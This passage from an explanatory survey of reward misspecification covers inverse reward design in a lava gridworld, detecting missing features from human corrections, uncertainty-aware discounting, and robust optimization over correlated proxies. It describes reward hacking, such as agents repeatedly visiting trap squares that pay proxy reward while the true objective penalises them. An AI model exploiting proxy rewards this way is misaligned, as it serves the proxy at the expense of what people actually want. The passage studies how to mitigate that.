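Neth concludes that people should expect to replace their proxies, including the benchmarks they use to measure AI. Neth thinks sceptics are often reasonably updating an imperfect proxy when they propose a harder test of intelligence after a system beats the old one, though others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Cognition similarly added new criteria to its coding benchmark, but only after its staff had thought of them.

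### Treating the reward as evidence

When Alice's robot reaches lava, it wrongly treats her reward as a complete definition of what she wants. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the reward as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she had in mind when she wrote the reward.

A course of events ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses. Its reward is w · φ(ξ), where w is a list of weights. Alice's true weights are w*, but she writes down w̃. In the environment she is thinking about, a robot that follows w̃ produces average features φ̃. The method assumes that the probability of her writing w̃ is proportional to

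exp(β w* · φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they are considering. It implies nothing about how those rewards work elsewhere.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is how probable each possible list of true weights is once the robot has seen Alice's reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

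P(w) is the prior probability, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares the behaviour her reward produces with the behaviour the alternatives would have produced, so weights don't become more probable just by rating every possible behaviour highly.

Alice's training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes. The formula always multiplies the weight on lava by zero, so that weight doesn't affect the result. After seeing her reward, the robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before, even though she gave lava a weight of zero by leaving it out.

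This uncertainty helps only if the robot's planner uses it. Suppose the robot gains 10 reward for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A short path takes five steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes nine. The robot considers three weights for lava equally likely.

| Weight on lava | Value of the short path | Value of the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
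| 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 1 |
| Worst case | −5 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the short path, as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which samples lists of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole path, because the planner then needs only one sample that gives lava a low reward, and that sample doesn't have to give every other terrain a low reward too.

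### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grids by counting how often a robot entered a lava square. The training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test grid was lava. When the robot's features included a separate indicator for lava, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it, entering lava much less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally.

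The harder version removed that indicator and gave the robot 50 raw numbers for each square. Alice's reward was either a formula fitted to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or a set of values for the labels her classifier assigned. With the fitted formula, the method worked almost as well as before. With the classifier, every method did worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

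Another test used two sensors whose readings matched on every terrain in training. Lava, which was not in the training data, read as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot treated rewards based on either sensor as equally plausible, so it went to a target that read as one on both. Armstrong's concept extrapolation relies on a similar idea.

### What the robot has to be able to detect

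Inverse reward design can make up for a gap in the designer's ontology or the reward's, but not for one in the agent's. The experiment shows an important case where the method worked without anyone having to think of lava. But the robot's own input must still respond to lava. If lava and dirt produce the same features φ, then w · φ is the same for both under every possible w. All the samples then give lava and dirt the same reward, so even the most cautious planner treats lava as no riskier than dirt.

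Detecting the difference may not be enough either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing each terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers may distinguish lava from dirt, but probably no weighted sum of them would rank the terrains correctly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still uses a weighted sum of features chosen in advance as the proxy, but it allows the true reward to take other forms, provided that the robot has a prior over them and can update it. Someone must still provide a prior that includes the true reward or something close to it.

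Caution can also make the robot miss good outcomes. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, the numbers in the table would be the same and the robot would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. Asking would work well for lava, which Alice would recognise at once, but less well for a hazard she had never heard of.

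### When no reward fits a person's corrections

Inverse reward design assumes that at least one of the robot's candidate rewards is roughly right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of this assumption.

Their robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table, and a person shows it how by guiding it. The robot knows about three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Each hypothesis θ gives weights to these features, and so gives each path a cost C. The robot assumes that the person chooses a path with probability proportional to

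exp(−β C).

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the optimal path more reliably. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ and call it "situational confidence".

Suppose there are three possible paths, with costs of 1, 1 and 3 under some hypothesis, and the person takes the third. The probability of that choice is 33% if β is 0 but only 6% if β is 1. If this hypothesis is right, the person was probably moving at random. When the same is true of every hypothesis, it is more likely that the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the demonstration.

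Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

The test failed when the missing feature, distance from the person's body, was correlated with a known one, distance from the laptop. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for those, so more varied demonstrations can reveal that a feature is missing.

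Bobu and colleagues also adapted the test to a robot that is already moving when someone pushes it. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the real push is much larger, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot learns less from it. In a study with 12 participants, when people corrected a feature the robot didn't know, this method brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they were asking for (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the robot knew the feature.

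Ignoring a push keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion, such as that it should move the cup closer to the table when the person was only trying to hold the cup upright. The robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

The test works even if nobody can name the missing variable, but the person has to care about it and act on it. A householder who has never heard of carbon monoxide won't push the robot away from the boiler's flue, so the robot's confidence will stay high. Low confidence can also have causes other than a missing variable. The formula for staying close to the table favoured moving the cup down at once, while most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

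Bobu and colleagues expect the test to be weaker when the robot can consider many more hypotheses, because one of them will usually explain any single demonstration. The reward models used with language models are large networks that can fit very complicated patterns, so this limitation is serious for them.

### Discounting rewards that estimates disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that an agent should give less weight to rewards it has reason to doubt. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's long-run value, and several annotators rate the action. Its score for the action is

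μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average estimate, σₘ is the spread of the five estimates and σₕ is the spread of the ratings. The other symbols set the strength of the discount. With the values Singha uses, an action worth 8 with a spread of 1 from each source scores 2.67, so the agent prefers an action worth 4 with no spread.

The central assumption is that the average error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of the two spreads. This means that where the reward is badly wrong, either the estimates or the annotators will disagree.

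The main test is a 10-by-10 grid where three trap squares give the agent 4 points even though the true objective penalises them. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three established methods that constrain an agent in other ways did no better than the standard agent.

Singha's new agent was not especially good at the task. Reaching the goal adds 10 points, each step subtracts 0.1, and an episode lasts at most 80 steps, so an agent that always reached the goal would average at least 2 points per episode. The new agent averaged 1.23, so it must have missed the goal in some episodes.

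The annotators were also simulated, and one annotator's ratings varied five times as much at traps as elsewhere, so the feedback showed the agent where the traps were. On a smaller grid, the discount cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4 without any annotators, and to about zero with them. The spread of the agent's own estimates therefore accounted for much of the reduction.

Neither the spread among the estimates nor the spread among the annotators reliably reveals a missing variable. If the rewards and ratings depend only on whether a room is tidy, all five estimates and all the annotators can agree perfectly while the proxy is wrong by 7.5 about the vase, which makes the central assumption false. The method could still help if some annotators see the vase and others don't, or if the missing variable comes with unfamiliar inputs that make the estimates diverge.

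The formula can also favor the worse action when values are negative. An action worth −9 with a total spread of 2 scores −3, which ranks it above an action that is certain to be worth −4. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with a positive value.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the designer has a reference policy, such as one that people have used for some time, and that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation, r, over the states and actions this policy visits. Many reward functions satisfy this condition. Their method trains the policy with the best worst-case performance across those functions.

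They prove that if the true reward is among these functions, the new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. Both g and the improvement are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.9 and g is 1, the lower bound on the improvement is 0.46 when χ² is 2 and −0.41 when χ² is 10. In the second case, the same gain in proxy reward could leave people worse off.

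Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and its average reward was higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

This uncertainty covers more than wrong weights, because the candidate rewards can be any function of the recorded state and action. If the robot's records include the vase, some candidates penalise breaking it even though the proxy doesn't. The guarantee also excludes policies that enter states the reference policy never visits, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy always goes around the vase, the robot has to do the same, even if nobody has considered vases.

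The protection from a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour depends on what the records contain. Suppose the reference policy used to cross the middle of the room, and the owner then puts a vase there. If the records contain only positions and dust, the route through the vase looks familiar, so the penalty doesn't apply.

The designer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. If they estimate r from trials in which the vase never broke, the vase can't lower the correlation, and r may seem close to 1. The penalty disappears at r = 1, so designers who are least aware of what the proxy omits may set the weakest penalty.

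Liu and colleagues offer a second version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It is easier to interpret because its worst-case reward is a short list of weights. But it protects only against wrong weights on those features. If vases are not among the features, none of the rewards covered by the method can depend on them.
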